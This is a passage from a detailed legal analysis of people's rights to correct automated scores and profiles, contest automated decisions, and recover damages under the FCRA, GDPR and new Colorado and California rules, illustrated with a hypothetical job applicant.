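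Equifax still denies breaking the law, and because the case settled, no court has finally decided whether the accuracy duty covers scores. The statute's wording favours the consumers because a score is plainly information about a person, and the CFPB reached the same conclusion in its 2025 order. The safest reading is that the duty covers miscalculation, but it probably doesn't help someone who thinks a correctly calculated score gives too much weight to an old debt.

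If the plaintiffs in *Kistler* persuade the courts that match scores are consumer reports, the same reasoning could apply to hiring software. A parser that drops one of an applicant's jobs causes much the same error as Equifax's server did, because in both cases the score no longer reflects the facts the model was supposed to use.

### Predictions under the GDPR

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for their purpose. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement. Neither article makes an exception for scores or predictions.

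In the case of Peter Nowak, an accountancy candidate who wanted to see his exam script, the Court of Justice held that whether data are accurate depends on their purpose. An exam script is meant to show what the candidate knew on the day, and wrong answers do show that, so Nowak had no legal right to correct them afterwards. But the court said the data would be inaccurate if, for example, somebody had mixed up two candidates' scripts or lost some of the pages, or if the examiner's comments didn't record what the examiner actually thought.

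These examples also fit scoring software. A match score calculated from a namesake's career is like a mixed-up exam script, a résumé that lost a job in the parser is like a script with missing pages, and a score altered by a coding error is like a comment that misstates the examiner's view. In each case the person can show an error without arguing about the model, which an applicant who merely thinks that a 2 should be a 4 cannot do.

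The EU's data protection authorities took a similar view in their joint 2018 guidelines on profiling. They said the right to correction covers both the data that go into a profile and the resulting score or category. In their example, a computer places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if the patient never gets the disease, because it indicates only a raised probability. The patient can still add a statement, for instance with the results of a more detailed test.

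### Colorado's narrower right

Colorado's SB 26-189 will let people correct personal data after software has contributed to an adverse outcome. The right covers only "factually incorrect personal data", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the Act as signed on May 14. It doesn't extend to opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law firm's blog that described the bill just after it passed on May 12. CITI Program, a training organisation, describes the same exclusion in the signed Act.

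The exclusion fits the definition of automated technology in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. Such technology processes personal data and generates output, including predictions, rankings and scores. People can correct the personal data, but if they object to the output, they have to use a separate right to human review.

For most errors described so far, this gives much the same protection as European law. An applicant can correct the job title or address and then ask for the decision to be reconsidered. The two differ when the inputs are right but the calculation is wrong. If Equifax's coding error happened in Colorado after January 1, 2027, a borrower would have no incorrect fact to correct, whereas under the GDPR the borrower could argue that the score itself was inaccurate.

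Some exclusion was sensible, because a lender can't let applicants edit their risk scores, but Colorado's lawmakers could have excluded only disagreements with a correctly calculated score. Colorado's correction right is broader than the state's ordinary privacy law in one respect, because it applies to some data that the privacy law exempts on the grounds that a federal financial privacy act already covers them. A bank therefore can't use that exemption to refuse to correct those data.

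### A right to reasonable inferences

Correcting inputs doesn't help people whose data are accurate if the prediction about them rests on weak evidence. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the Oxford scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European law gives people much weaker control over inferences than over the data they supply, and that *Nowak* left the content of assessments largely beyond correction. They propose a right to reasonable inferences as a remedy.

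Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which are hard to verify, are used in important decisions, and either invade privacy or may damage a reputation. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is relevant to the decision. It would also have to show that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

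A probability isn't false merely because one case turns out otherwise. Suppose a vendor gives each of 1,000 job applicants a 70 percent chance of leaving within a year. An employer hires them all, and 700 leave within the year. The prediction was right about the group, and the 300 who stayed can't prove it wrong by pointing out that they did. When they applied, nobody could have known who would stay.

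Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal largely avoids this objection because its test is whether the company had good grounds for the figure, not whether the figure came true. If only 400 of the 1,000 had left, 70 percent would have been far too high for the group, and the vendor could have discovered this by checking its records, while no single applicant could have. Because only the company has the evidence, it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the company.

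However, good results for a group don't settle what figure a particular person should get. For example, 70 percent of people with long commutes might leave, but only 30 percent of those who also stayed ten years in their last job. A woman in the smaller group belongs to both, and both figures can be correct. A vendor that never looked at her last job could pass a test of average reliability and still treat her unfairly, which is why the proposal's separate test of relevance matters.

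Vendors may also lack the evidence to pass, because nobody knows how long rejected applicants would have stayed. A strict standard would stop companies from using many such predictions. That would matter little for predictions about whether an applicant will leave soon, because employers can ask applicants about their plans, but it would do more harm in fraud checks. Regulators and courts would have to decide how much evidence counts as "reasonable" in each field.

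### One applicant with three errors

Suppose Maria Lopez of Ohio applies for another job. A screening company's file on her still contains the Texas woman's conviction, and now also two of that woman's jobs. A marketing broker still lists the address Maria moved out of last year, which is 60 miles from the employer. A hiring vendor combines the data and predicts that she is likely to leave the job soon.

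The vendor's model starts everyone at a 20 percent chance of leaving within a year. It adds 25 points for a commute of more than 40 miles and 25 for three or more jobs in five years. Maria has had one job in that time, but her file also includes her namesake's two, so the model gives her 70 percent. The employer rejects anyone above 50. Correcting either the address or the jobs would lower her score to 45 percent, and correcting both would lower it to 20.

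The table shows what each law would let her do if it applied. It omits the GDPR's separate limits on private use of criminal records.

| | FCRA | GDPR | Colorado, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The namesake's conviction and jobs | Yes, by disputing them with the screening company | Yes, with any company that holds them | Yes, with the employer, if its software used them |
| The old address | No, if the broker isn't a consumer reporting agency | Yes, with the broker, vendor and employer | Yes, with the employer, if its software used it |
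| "Likely to leave soon" | Not unless courts treat match scores as consumer reports | Yes, where the inputs or calculation were wrong; otherwise she can add a statement | No, but she can correct the inputs |
| New score after a correction | No express duty | No express duty, but the old score is itself open to correction | No automatic recalculation, but she can request human review |
| Copies held elsewhere | Partly | Recipients must usually be told | The official summary mentions no such duty |

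The FCRA might not help with the address even if the holder were an agency. Jessica Nelson found two addresses that weren't hers in her Experian report, along with a misspelled maiden name and a wrong digit in her Social Security number, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion* (2023). The judge accepted that Experian may have violated the plain words of the FCRA by not reinvestigating these errors. But she lost because it was not objectively unreasonable for Experian to think that the duty didn't cover such details. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it is a poor fit for modern scoring, where an address can count as much as a missed payment.

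All three laws are weakest on recalculating scores. Once the screening company deletes the two jobs, any later score will use the corrected file, but the 70 percent score the employer already has won't change automatically. European law helps most here. A score that depends on another woman's jobs resembles the mixed-up script in *Nowak*, so Maria can ask the employer and the vendor to correct or erase it, and can have them restrict its use while they check. In Colorado she would correct the inputs and request human review of the decision. The employer has 30 days to respond to the correction, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*.

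European law also does more to pass corrections on. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that corrects personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company must also name those recipients if the person asks. If the broker corrects the address, it should inform the vendor. But it doesn't have to inform a second broker that bought the address from someone else.

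Under the FCRA, Maria has to do more herself. The screening company must tell past recipients about the deletion only if she asks and names them, and only if they received the report within the past two years for employment or the past six months for other purposes. Furnishers must correct their errors with the agencies they supply, but that rule doesn't help her because the Texas court never made an error. Any other screening company that matched the conviction to her by name and birth date will keep reporting it until she disputes it there too.

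She also couldn't have obtained the more complete solution the 2022 plaintiffs requested, an order that Equifax tell each affected person what it had misreported and to whom. Judge May refused because the FCRA doesn't give private plaintiffs a general power to obtain such orders, Maatman and colleagues report.

A correction may not last. The CFPB found that Equifax sometimes let furnishers' bulk updates overwrite information it had already corrected. If the employer fixes Maria's address but the broker doesn't, the vendor's next data delivery could restore the old one.

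## Human review and the right to contest a decision

Correcting a record doesn't reverse a refusal based on it. When the screening company deletes the other woman's conviction from Maria Lopez's file, the FCRA doesn't require the employer to reconsider her application. Nor does the Act require a bank that closed an account over a false entry to reopen it. The screening company has 30 days to investigate, while employers commonly wait only five business days, so the correction can arrive three weeks after somebody else got the job. Lindsey Kidd lost the job in Georgia because of a similar delay.

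Some employers will reconsider voluntarily, especially if they had already chosen the applicant. To force an employer to reconsider, a person needs a right to contest the decision itself. European law has included such a right since 1995, and Colorado and California have now written their own versions.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing, including profiling, and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. The Court of Justice reads the article as a general prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

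Three exceptions allow a company to automate a decision: when automation is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, and when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own suitable safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, are subject to tighter limits.

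Companies can most easily avoid Article 22 through the word "solely". If a bank employee has to click a button before the refusal goes out, the bank can argue that a person decided. The EU's data protection authorities rejected this argument in their 2018 guidelines, saying that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

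A recruiter who honestly weighs a wrong match score along with other evidence has made a human decision, so Article 22 gives the applicant no right to contest it. The applicant can still see and correct the data.

### When the score is the decision

A bank refused a loan to a German woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a low score for her from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and erase data she considered wrong. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and it argued that its customers, such as the bank, made the decisions. If so, Article 22 didn't apply to SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't explain the score.

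In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held (C-634/21) that automatically producing a score about a person is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score to start, carry out or end a contract with that person. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The judges didn't say how strong the reliance must be. An employer that reads only the 200 applications with the highest match scores seems to rely on the score heavily enough, at least for the applicants it skips. A bank that treats a fraud score as one of ten signals and then calls the customer probably doesn't.

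The ruling lets people take their objection to the company that knows how it calculated the score. Its practical value is limited, though, because even if OQ persuaded SCHUFA to recalculate her score, she would still have to go back to the bank for a loan. SCHUFA also had no contract with her that could make the automated score necessary, and the judges left the German court to decide whether a national law permitted the scoring.

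### The drivers Uber removed for fraud

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged irregularities in their use of the app. Uber said members of its risk team had examined the cases before closing the accounts, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

The appeal judges found that the human review was little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, or that they had influenced the outcome. No one had spoken to the drivers before the decision. The judges therefore treated the closures as automated decisions and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the logic behind them.

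The failure to talk to drivers probably mattered most. A driver may have an innocent reason for an odd route, such as a closed road, that doesn't appear in the trip data. Even a well-qualified reviewer can't discover that reason from the flag and the trip data alone. Michigan's unemployment system had the same weakness when it treated every mismatch between records as fraud.

### Changes in Britain and a proposal in Brussels

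The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it in February 2026, when new provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. British companies can now automate significant decisions on most of the legal grounds in data protection law, including their own legitimate interests. The older, stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

A company must still tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention on request and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision came from profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

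The change probably matters less than it seems to for someone who has already been refused, because they can still contest the decision. It mainly affects how many people receive automated refusals. A company that once had to show automation was necessary for a contract can now automate to save money.

The European Commission proposed a more modest change in November 2025, in a part of its Digital Omnibus package separate from the AI Act amendment. The change would rewrite Article 22 as a list of when companies may automate decisions. It would also specify that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. A lender could then automate its refusals without showing that its staff could not handle them. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal, which still appears to be under negotiation.

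### Colorado's reviewer

Colorado's SB 26-189 lets a person ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" of an adverse outcome, to the extent commercially reasonable. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*, the reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider relevant primary evidence, not default to the system's output, and have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it. The introduced bill, Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), specified that this doesn't require disclosing source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

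This right is broader than Article 22 because it can apply even when a person made the final decision, if the software materially influenced it. Staney reports that the rules adopted in November presume such influence if the employer reviewed a score before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the recruiter analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A manager who interviews every candidate and reads their work samples can probably show this, but one who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't.

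One form of proof suggested in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) is a judgement that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output. Such a record is much better evidence than a recruiter's later memory of having ignored the score.

An employer that rebuts the presumption does not have to offer a review under the Act. This makes sense when the first decision was careful, but a careful recruiter can rely on a wrong background record as easily as software can. The applicant would then have to rely on the chance to respond that the FCRA gives before a rejection.

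The rules give a company 10 days to confirm a request for review and 45 days to complete it. Under the August draft, according to Ogletree Deakins (2026), the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. The more serious the outcome, the more the reviewer should know about the subject. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) adds that the company would have to record the reviewer's qualifications, the evidence considered, the result and a written justification. The adopted rules also bar AI from assisting in the review, according to Staney.

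Under the August draft, the company must pause the adverse outcome, where possible, during the review and while it corrects the data. A bank can usually keep an account open for 45 days, perhaps with a limit on transfers, but an employer can rarely hold a vacancy that long. An applicant whose challenge succeeds may therefore get only a place in the next round of hiring.

According to Ogletree Deakins, the draft describes two kinds of review. If the person suggests the software malfunctioned, the company may correct it and rerun the decision. If they argue that it considered the wrong factors or lacked relevant information, the reviewer would probably consider further evidence from them. A wrong profile doesn't clearly belong to either kind, because the software can work as designed while using another woman's work history. Maria should therefore ask the employer to correct the two jobs and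 rerun the score, and also send her own employment records in case it refuses.

A company can decline a review that isn't commercially reasonable. Under the draft, that depends on the size and reversibility of the harm, the value of looking at the evidence, the company's size, the cost, and whether qualified reviewers are available. A review is presumed reasonable after a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". Ogletree Deakins thinks firing someone could trigger the presumption. An ordinary job rejection seems less likely to, so a small employer might refuse to review one.

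These rights may do little for people with fraud flags because, according to Seyfarth, the signed Act excludes fraud prevention activities. An applicant whose employer ignores a request can't sue under the Act. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, and the court order in the xAI case has paused enforcement.

### California's appeal and its exception for hiring

Unlike Colorado's, California's regulations on automated decision-making technology generally require a business to let people opt out of an automated decision and use an alternative process, unless it offers a human appeal afterwards. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the person who hears the appeal must have the authority to overturn the decision.

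However, the requirement doesn't apply to a tool that an employer uses solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Most vendors would describe their match scores that way, so an applicant in California may have no right to opt out or appeal, although they can still ask what the system concluded about them.

Applicants could sometimes argue that the exception doesn't apply. A score that predicts whether someone will resign doesn't assess their ability to do the job. A tool that often drops jobs from people's résumés arguably doesn't work for its purpose, but an applicant who knows only about their own case would struggle to prove that.

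California's legislature also passed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", at the end of August 2026. According to Epstein Becker Green (2026), it would forbid employers to fire or discipline anyone based on software alone. A person would have to oversee each decision, and the employer would need independent verification. Workers could sue, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation and possibly punitive damages and lawyers' fees. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader version in October 2025 and had until September 30, 2026 to sign or veto this one.

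The bill covers independent contractors, and its verification rule resembles what the Amsterdam judges found missing at Uber. But its human oversight rule covers only firing and discipline, so it wouldn't give a rejected job applicant a human reviewer.

### How often reviewers copy the machine

All these rules assume that a person will notice what the software got wrong. Experiments give reasons to doubt this, even when the reviewers are experts. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Half received correct advice throughout, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

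Doctors who got correct advice from the model averaged 84.9 percent, and those who got flawed advice in three cases averaged 73.3 percent. If those three cases account for the whole difference, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points in each. The doctors could see the facts of each case and were free to ignore the model.

Hiring experiments have found a similar effect. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates of different races with equally good résumés. Without AI, or with a neutral system, participants chose the groups at equal rates. When a simulated system favoured one group, participants chose that group in up to 90 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence that people copy a system's mistakes than it may seem, because a recommendation is a convenient way to choose between equal candidates. But it does show that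 adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself remove a pattern the software introduced.

Professional experience may not help human reviewers much. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, which suggests that they weren't judging the quality of the advice.

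Reviewers can miss more errors when rejecting a suggestion takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 participants check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Requiring some participants to correct every suggestion they marked as wrong made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

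A recruiter who must write a justification for overriding a score, but not for following it, is in much the same position as those participants. Colorado's draft avoids this problem in principle by requiring a written justification for either outcome.

People don't always defer to AI, though. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall because they overrated their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI seemed confident. Showing people the predictions brought almost no benefit over letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leaving the uncertain ones to people. A bank could divide the work the same way, but a wrong profile can make its software confident in a wrong decision, and the system would then decide the case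 automatically when it needed human review.

These experiments tested routine checking, in which the reviewer has no particular reason to suspect an error. A review that a rejected person requests starts with an objection and perhaps new documents, so it should catch more errors than the results above suggest. None of these five studies measured how many.

### Evidence from outside the profile

Suppose a reviewer opens Maria Lopez's case and sees a 70 percent chance of leaving, three jobs in five years and an address 60 miles away. These details support one another. The reviewer can check the arithmetic, agree that the employer rejects anyone above 50 percent, and confirm the rejection in good faith. Giving the reviewer more time with the same information wouldn't help.

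The reviewer would notice, on comparing her résumé with the profile, that two of the jobs appear in only one of them. A phone call would establish her correct address. The table lists some errors from earlier examples and the evidence that would expose them.

| Error | What the reviewer sees in the profile | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A namesake's conviction | A conviction with a matching name and birth date | The court file, which may give a middle name or address |
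| An old address | A complete and plausible address | A recent bill or tenancy agreement |
| A job dropped by the parser | A career gap or too little experience | The original résumé |
| A placeholder value | An ordinary height or weight | The person's own answer |
| A badly calibrated prediction | A score | The outcomes of past applicants with the same score |

The applicant can supply most of this evidence, but only after learning what to dispute. A reviewer can't ask Maria for proof of her address if neither of them knows that the address affected her score. A useful review therefore depends in practice on a right to an explanation, such as the one the Court of Justice strengthened in C-203/22. The applicant can't supply evidence of the last error in the table, because only the vendor or employer has the records that would reveal it.

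Reviewers should also be careful with outside evidence. An impostor can send a forged bill, and two brokers' files may share a mistake because both brokers bought the data from the same source, so matching files don't necessarily confirm each other. A reviewer should prefer the original record, or a document from somebody who dealt with the person directly.

The order in which the reviewer sees the material probably matters too. A reviewer who first reads the application and the objection, and writes down a provisional view, can't use the score as a shortcut. They can look at the score afterwards to find out where the software went wrong. This takes little extra work and leaves a record of what the reviewer thought.

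A company can also test its reviewers by adding a few files with known errors to their work and counting how many they catch. The overturn rate is another useful sign. If one in 20 contested refusals were wrong and reviewers caught every mistake, the chance that they would overturn none of 60 would be about 5 percent. A company that has never overturned a decision in hundreds of reviews should suspect that its reviewers are missing errors before it concludes that its software is accurate.

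### The cost of human review

Companies object that human review is expensive. In October 2026, business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked Colorado's Attorney General to revisit the draft rules, complaining that they conflicted with existing laws and left too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, named human review among the duties with the greatest impact and said the state had published no quantitative estimate of the costs. The Chamber wanted companies to have at least 12 months to comply after the final rules were published, or else a grace period or staged deadlines.

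The complaint about the missing estimate is fair, since the total depends heavily on how many people ask for a review. The vacancy with 2,404 applicants leaves 2,403 people without the job. In Britain, complaints to the ombudsman that mentioned Cifas came to about 1.6 percent of the misuse markers filed in a year. If 2 percent of the rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the employer would need roughly 24 hours of staff time.

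If 10 percent asked for a review, the reviews would take about 120 hours, more than the 80 hours it would take to read every application for two minutes. That rate is plausible because people will learn about the right from Colorado's notices and can use software to write a request in seconds. An employer in this position might sensibly screen out fewer people automatically.

However, not every complaint needs a full review. In a comment filed on the Colorado rules and published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong before they can bring a material objection. Better notices would also save the company money. If Maria can write that two of the jobs in her file aren't hers, the reviewer can compare the file with her résumé in five minutes. At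 that speed, 240 requests would take 20 hours.

One review can also help applicants who never asked for one. If a parser dropped a job from one résumé because of its layout, it has probably done the same to other applicants, and the vendor can fix the fault and rescore them all. This works only if the reviewer reports the cause to the vendor as well as putting the original applicant back on the list.

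## Who is liable among suppliers, brokers, vendors and decision-makers

A successful review might put Maria Lopez back on the employer's list, but it doesn't compensate her for the months she spent without the job. To recover that money, she has to show that a company owed her a specific duty, that it broke that duty, and that the breach caused her loss. No general rule of American law makes a company pay because it refused someone by mistake. An employer can usually reject an applicant for a mistaken reason, as long as the reason isn't illegal, such as race.

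### Suppliers and the dispute that has to come first

Under the FCRA, a furnisher such as a phone company may not report a debt that it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is wrong. It must also correct any mistake it discovers later. Customers can't sue over either duty, because only federal and state officials can enforce them.

The rule on known errors is also narrow. A customer's complaint alone doesn't give a furnisher "reasonable cause" to believe an item is wrong, and a furnisher that clearly gives customers an address for complaints is exempt from the rule. An exempt furnisher has to stop reporting an item only if a customer has complained to that address and the item is wrong.

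A customer gains the right to sue by disputing the entry through the credit bureau. Once the bureau passes on the dispute, the phone company must investigate, review what the bureau sent, and fix or delete any entry that it finds wrong or can't verify. If it investigates carelessly, the customer can claim damages. A customer who complains only to the phone company can't, even if the company ignores the complaint.

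People often learn of a false entry from a refusal, so under this arrangement the furnisher normally owes them nothing for that first refusal. The usual defence is that companies supply data voluntarily and might stop if every mistake could lead to a lawsuit.

### Reporting agencies and the price of a breach

Consumer reporting agencies are more exposed. The person in the file can sue an agency for careless procedures, an incomplete disclosure or a poor investigation, without having disputed anything in the case of careless procedures. The U.S. Code's *Civil liability for willful noncompliance* and the provision that follows it set the damages:

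- For a negligent breach, the person recovers actual losses.
- For a wilful breach, the person recovers either actual losses or between $100 and $1,000, plus any punitive damages the court allows.

The company also pays a successful plaintiff's reasonable legal fees in both cases. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that a reckless breach counts as wilful, but that a company isn't reckless if it followed a reasonable but mistaken reading of the Act.

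Suppose a false conviction on a screening report delays Maria's next job by ten weeks, and she loses $1,000 a week in pay. If the screening company was negligent, she can recover $10,000. If she can't prove that the report cost her anything, she gets nothing for negligence, but could still get up to $1,000, plus punitive damages, for a wilful breach. She must sue within two years of discovering the violation, and no later than five years after it happened.

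Losses are easiest to prove for people who already had the work. In a letter to Congress, 38 consumer and advocacy groups (2026) describe an Uber driver who lost her account because SambaSafety, a background-check company, wrongly reported that the state had withdrawn her driving licence. She disputed the report twice and enclosed her valid licence, but SambaSafety never contacted the motor vehicle department. She lost 13 months of income, including about $7,000 a month in Alaska's summer season, and a jury awarded her actual and punitive damages. A job applicant with a wrong match score would find a loss much harder to prove, because someone else might have got the job anyway.

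Some agencies merge and resell other agencies' reports, and argue that they should be responsible only for copying those reports accurately. The letter cites several judges who disagreed. In one case, the tenant-screening company RentGrow reported an eviction lawsuit but not its dismissal, much as the broker did with the furniture customer. The data came from a TransUnion subsidiary, but the court held that RentGrow could be liable because it had warning signs that its supplier might be unreliable. In another case, a reseller's report included a grandmother's accounts, even though it showed two birth years, 1938 and 1987.

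The FCRA also generally bars people from suing agencies, furnishers or decision-makers for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over information they learned of through the Act's disclosures. The main exception is for companies that acted with malice or a wilful intent to injure.

### Decision-makers and brokers outside the Act

A job applicant can sue an employer that orders a background report without permission or rejects them without first showing them the report. A bank customer probably can't sue over a bank's failure to disclose that it relied on ChexSystems when it refused them. Most courts read a 2003 amendment as removing the private right to sue over the notice required after a refusal, so only federal agencies can enforce that requirement. The FCRA doesn't require the employer or the bank to check that the report is right.

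A broker that isn't a consumer reporting agency has no general federal duty of accuracy. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, but individuals can't sue under the FTC Act.

People harmed by false data may have a claim for defamation under state law. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages against Dun & Bradstreet, which had wrongly told five creditors that a Vermont building contractor was bankrupt. A 17-year-old paid by the company to read court filings had mistaken a former employee's bankruptcy for the contractor's. However, many states protect honest mistakes in business reports, and a marketing label such as "low income" is probably not defamatory.

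| Party | Main duty | Who can enforce it | What the person can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnisher, when it reports | Not to report known errors; to correct errors it finds | Federal and state officials | Nothing directly |
| Furnisher, after a dispute through an agency | To investigate and correct | The person and officials | FCRA damages |
| Consumer reporting agency | Reasonable procedures, disclosure and investigation | The person and officials | FCRA damages |
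| Employer using a background report | To get permission and show the report before rejecting | The person and officials | FCRA damages |
| Bank using a report | To send a notice after refusing | Federal agencies, on most courts' reading | Nothing directly |
| Broker outside the FCRA | No general federal duty of accuracy | The FTC, for unfair or deceptive practices | Possibly defamation damages |
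| Vendor outside the FCRA | Not to discriminate, if it acts as the employer's agent | The applicant and officials | Damages for discrimination |

### *Spokeo* and the need for concrete harm

A person whose rights a company has clearly violated may still be unable to sue in federal court. The Constitution limits those courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff has to show an injury that the company caused and that the court can remedy.

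Thomas Robins was unemployed when he discovered that Spokeo, a people-search website, described him as a wealthy, married professional with a graduate degree. He sued under the FCRA. In 2016 the Supreme Court voted six to two to send his case back to the appeals court, which hadn't considered whether his injury was concrete, meaning real and not abstract. The majority said a procedural violation alone wouldn't be enough, and found it hard to imagine how publishing a wrong zip code, without more, could do concrete harm.

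Scoring software can use a wrong address to raise someone's fraud score or predict that they will soon leave a job, so a wrong zip code is a reasonable example of a trivial error only when a person reads the profile. The appeals court later decided that Robins's injury was concrete, since even flattering mistakes can hurt a job seeker. The parties settled in 2019.

### *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court applied the same test to a whole class of consumers. Sergio Ramirez's credit report carried a terrorist-list alert because TransUnion had compared only names, a check it had offered businesses since 2002. After a car dealer refused to sell to him, his wife bought the car in her own name, and he cancelled a trip to Mexico.

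TransUnion already knew about the problem. It had flagged Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, as a match for a Sandra Cortes born in 1971, and Cortez had sued and won. The jury added a handwritten note to its verdict urging the company to overhaul its practices. TransUnion then required an exact match of names and called the result a "potential match", but it still didn't compare birth dates.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, for a total of more than $60 million. An appeals court reduced that to about $40 million.

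Before the trial, the two sides agreed that TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 of these people to businesses during the seven months the class covered. By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court held that these 1,853 had suffered a concrete injury, similar to defamation. The other 6,332 had the same alert but could recover nothing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared their files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion would send out the alerts later could perhaps have justified an order not to, but not damages. At the appeals court's rate of about $4,921 per person, the award would fall from $40 million to roughly $9 million.

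The plaintiffs replied that the law let them claim for 46 months, not just seven, and that people tend to request their files when they are about to apply for credit. They argued that TransUnion had therefore probably sent out many more of the reports outside those seven months. Kavanaugh called this a serious argument but said their lawyers should have proved it, for example by contacting the people concerned.

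Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had given each person a right to accurate reporting, and that violating that right was injury enough. Justice Elena Kagan, also in dissent, accepted that an injury must be concrete but thought the majority was overruling a judgement that was Congress's to make, as Howe explains in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*.

Comparing an undisclosed file to a letter kept in a drawer seems weak when the company's business is selling what it keeps there. But a rule that paid everyone with an error in their file would pay many people who never lost anything and never would. In practice, people can get damages in federal court only after an error has reached someone else, which leaves preventing that first disclosure mostly to regulators.

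### The way round through state courts

People without a concrete injury can sometimes bring an FCRA claim in state court, because the constitutional requirement of such an injury applies only in federal court. California's appeals courts disagree about whether the state allows this. Fliegel and Simons, in *California Courts of Appeal Split on State Law Standing Requirement*, describe a 2022 Fifth District ruling that requires a concrete injury and a June 4, 2026 First District ruling that doesn't.

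The 2026 case, *Askins v. CRST Expedited*, concerned an employer that allegedly ran background checks without proper disclosure and permission forms. The judges pointed out that in 1996 Congress added damages of $100 to $1,000 as an alternative to actual losses, which would make little sense if everyone had to prove an actual loss first. Until the state's highest court decides, a trial judge in California can choose which of the two rulings to follow. The 6,332 people the Supreme Court turned away would have had a much better chance under *Askins*.

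### A bill to cap damages

H.R. 5775, a House bill that doesn't appear to have become law, would reduce what people can recover under the FCRA. The 38 consumer and advocacy groups, which oppose the bill, say it would abolish punitive damages and cap total statutory and actual damages in a class action at $500,000. It would also limit lawyers' fees to 40 percent of the damages or $100,000, whichever is lower.

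If the cap had applied, each of the 1,853 people in *Ramirez* would have received at most about $270, and each of the roughly four million people in the Equifax settlement about 12 cents. In an individual case, a lawyer who won $10,000 for Maria could collect at most $4,000, which wouldn't pay for many days of work against a company that contests everything.

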